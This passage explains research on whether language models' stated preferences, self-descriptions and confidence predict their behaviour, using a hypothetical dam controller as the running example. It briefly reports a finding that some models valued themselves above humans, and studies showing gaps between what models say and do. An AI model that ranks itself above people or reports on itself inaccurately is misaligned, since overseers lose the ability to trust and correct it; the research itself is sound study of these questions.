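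A model might also act differently from how it answers. The evidence on this conflicts, according to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026). The paper lists *Utility Engineering* among several studies in which stated preferences or values predicted behaviour in particular settings, and cites four others that found persistent gaps between what models said and what they did. Engineers who want to know what a controller will do with the gates therefore need to watch it operate them, at least in simulation.

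Even if a model's preferences are real, their coherence is not a reason to trust it. Mazeika and colleagues found cases in which models valued themselves above humans, and they propose methods for controlling a model's utilities. The revenue controller could pass a test of coherent preferences and every probability test in this section.

### Whether models know their own answers

Logical inductors provably learn their own probabilities, but no theorem guarantees this for language models, so researchers test the models' self-knowledge. In one method, they describe a situation to a model, ask how it would respond, and then put it in that situation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the early results. Rudolf Laine and colleagues found in 2024 that several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were fairly good at predicting their own outputs. But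 when two rules fitted a situation equally well, the models did little better than chance at predicting which one they would follow.

Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and trained other models to predict that same behaviour. The models predicted themselves better than the other models did, which Binder and colleagues took as a sign of privileged access. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* gives a more modest explanation, in which a model predicts its own answer using the same concepts it would use to produce that answer. This gives it an advantage over a different model even if it isn't aware of how it works. Similarly, a person can guess which film she would choose tonight by imagining the choice, without knowing anything about her brain.

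*Strangers to Themselves* sets a higher standard by testing whether a model's description of itself predicts its behaviour across contexts better than a prediction based on how other models behave. The descriptions were generic, and more capable models did no better. If the program at the dam says it is cautious when readings conflict, and most similar programs would say and do the same, the engineers have learned little about their own program.

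Models seem to do better at detecting when they might be wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated GPT-4o's confidence in its answers from the probabilities it gave them, and then let it decline to answer. Its confidence predicted both its mistakes and when it would decline. The effect on declining was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or any other factor the paper considered. GPT-4o is an old model, but a controller with this ability would be useful because the engineers could have it call a person whenever its confidence was low.

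However, this need not involve much self-knowledge. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) argues that tests of confidence often mix up what a model knows about the world with what it knows about itself. For example, a model may be confident that Paris is the capital of France and unsure about the population of a small village because the first fact is common knowledge and the second is obscure. Anyone else could also guess which answer is more likely to be right.

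To avoid this problem, researchers can ask about something that happens only inside the model. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested eight openly available models this way, interfering with their computation in some trials and running sham trials for comparison. The models' reports carried no information about the interference, except that in two models the stated confidence predicted whether a report was correct. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a randomly chosen correct report had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 65% of the time, and for GLM-4-9B-0414 about 59%, where chance would be 50%. But Qwen's reports were correct in every sham trial and no real one, so its confidence only distinguished sham trials from real ones. Something in the model responded to the interference, but the model could not report it. Both models are small, and larger ones may do better.
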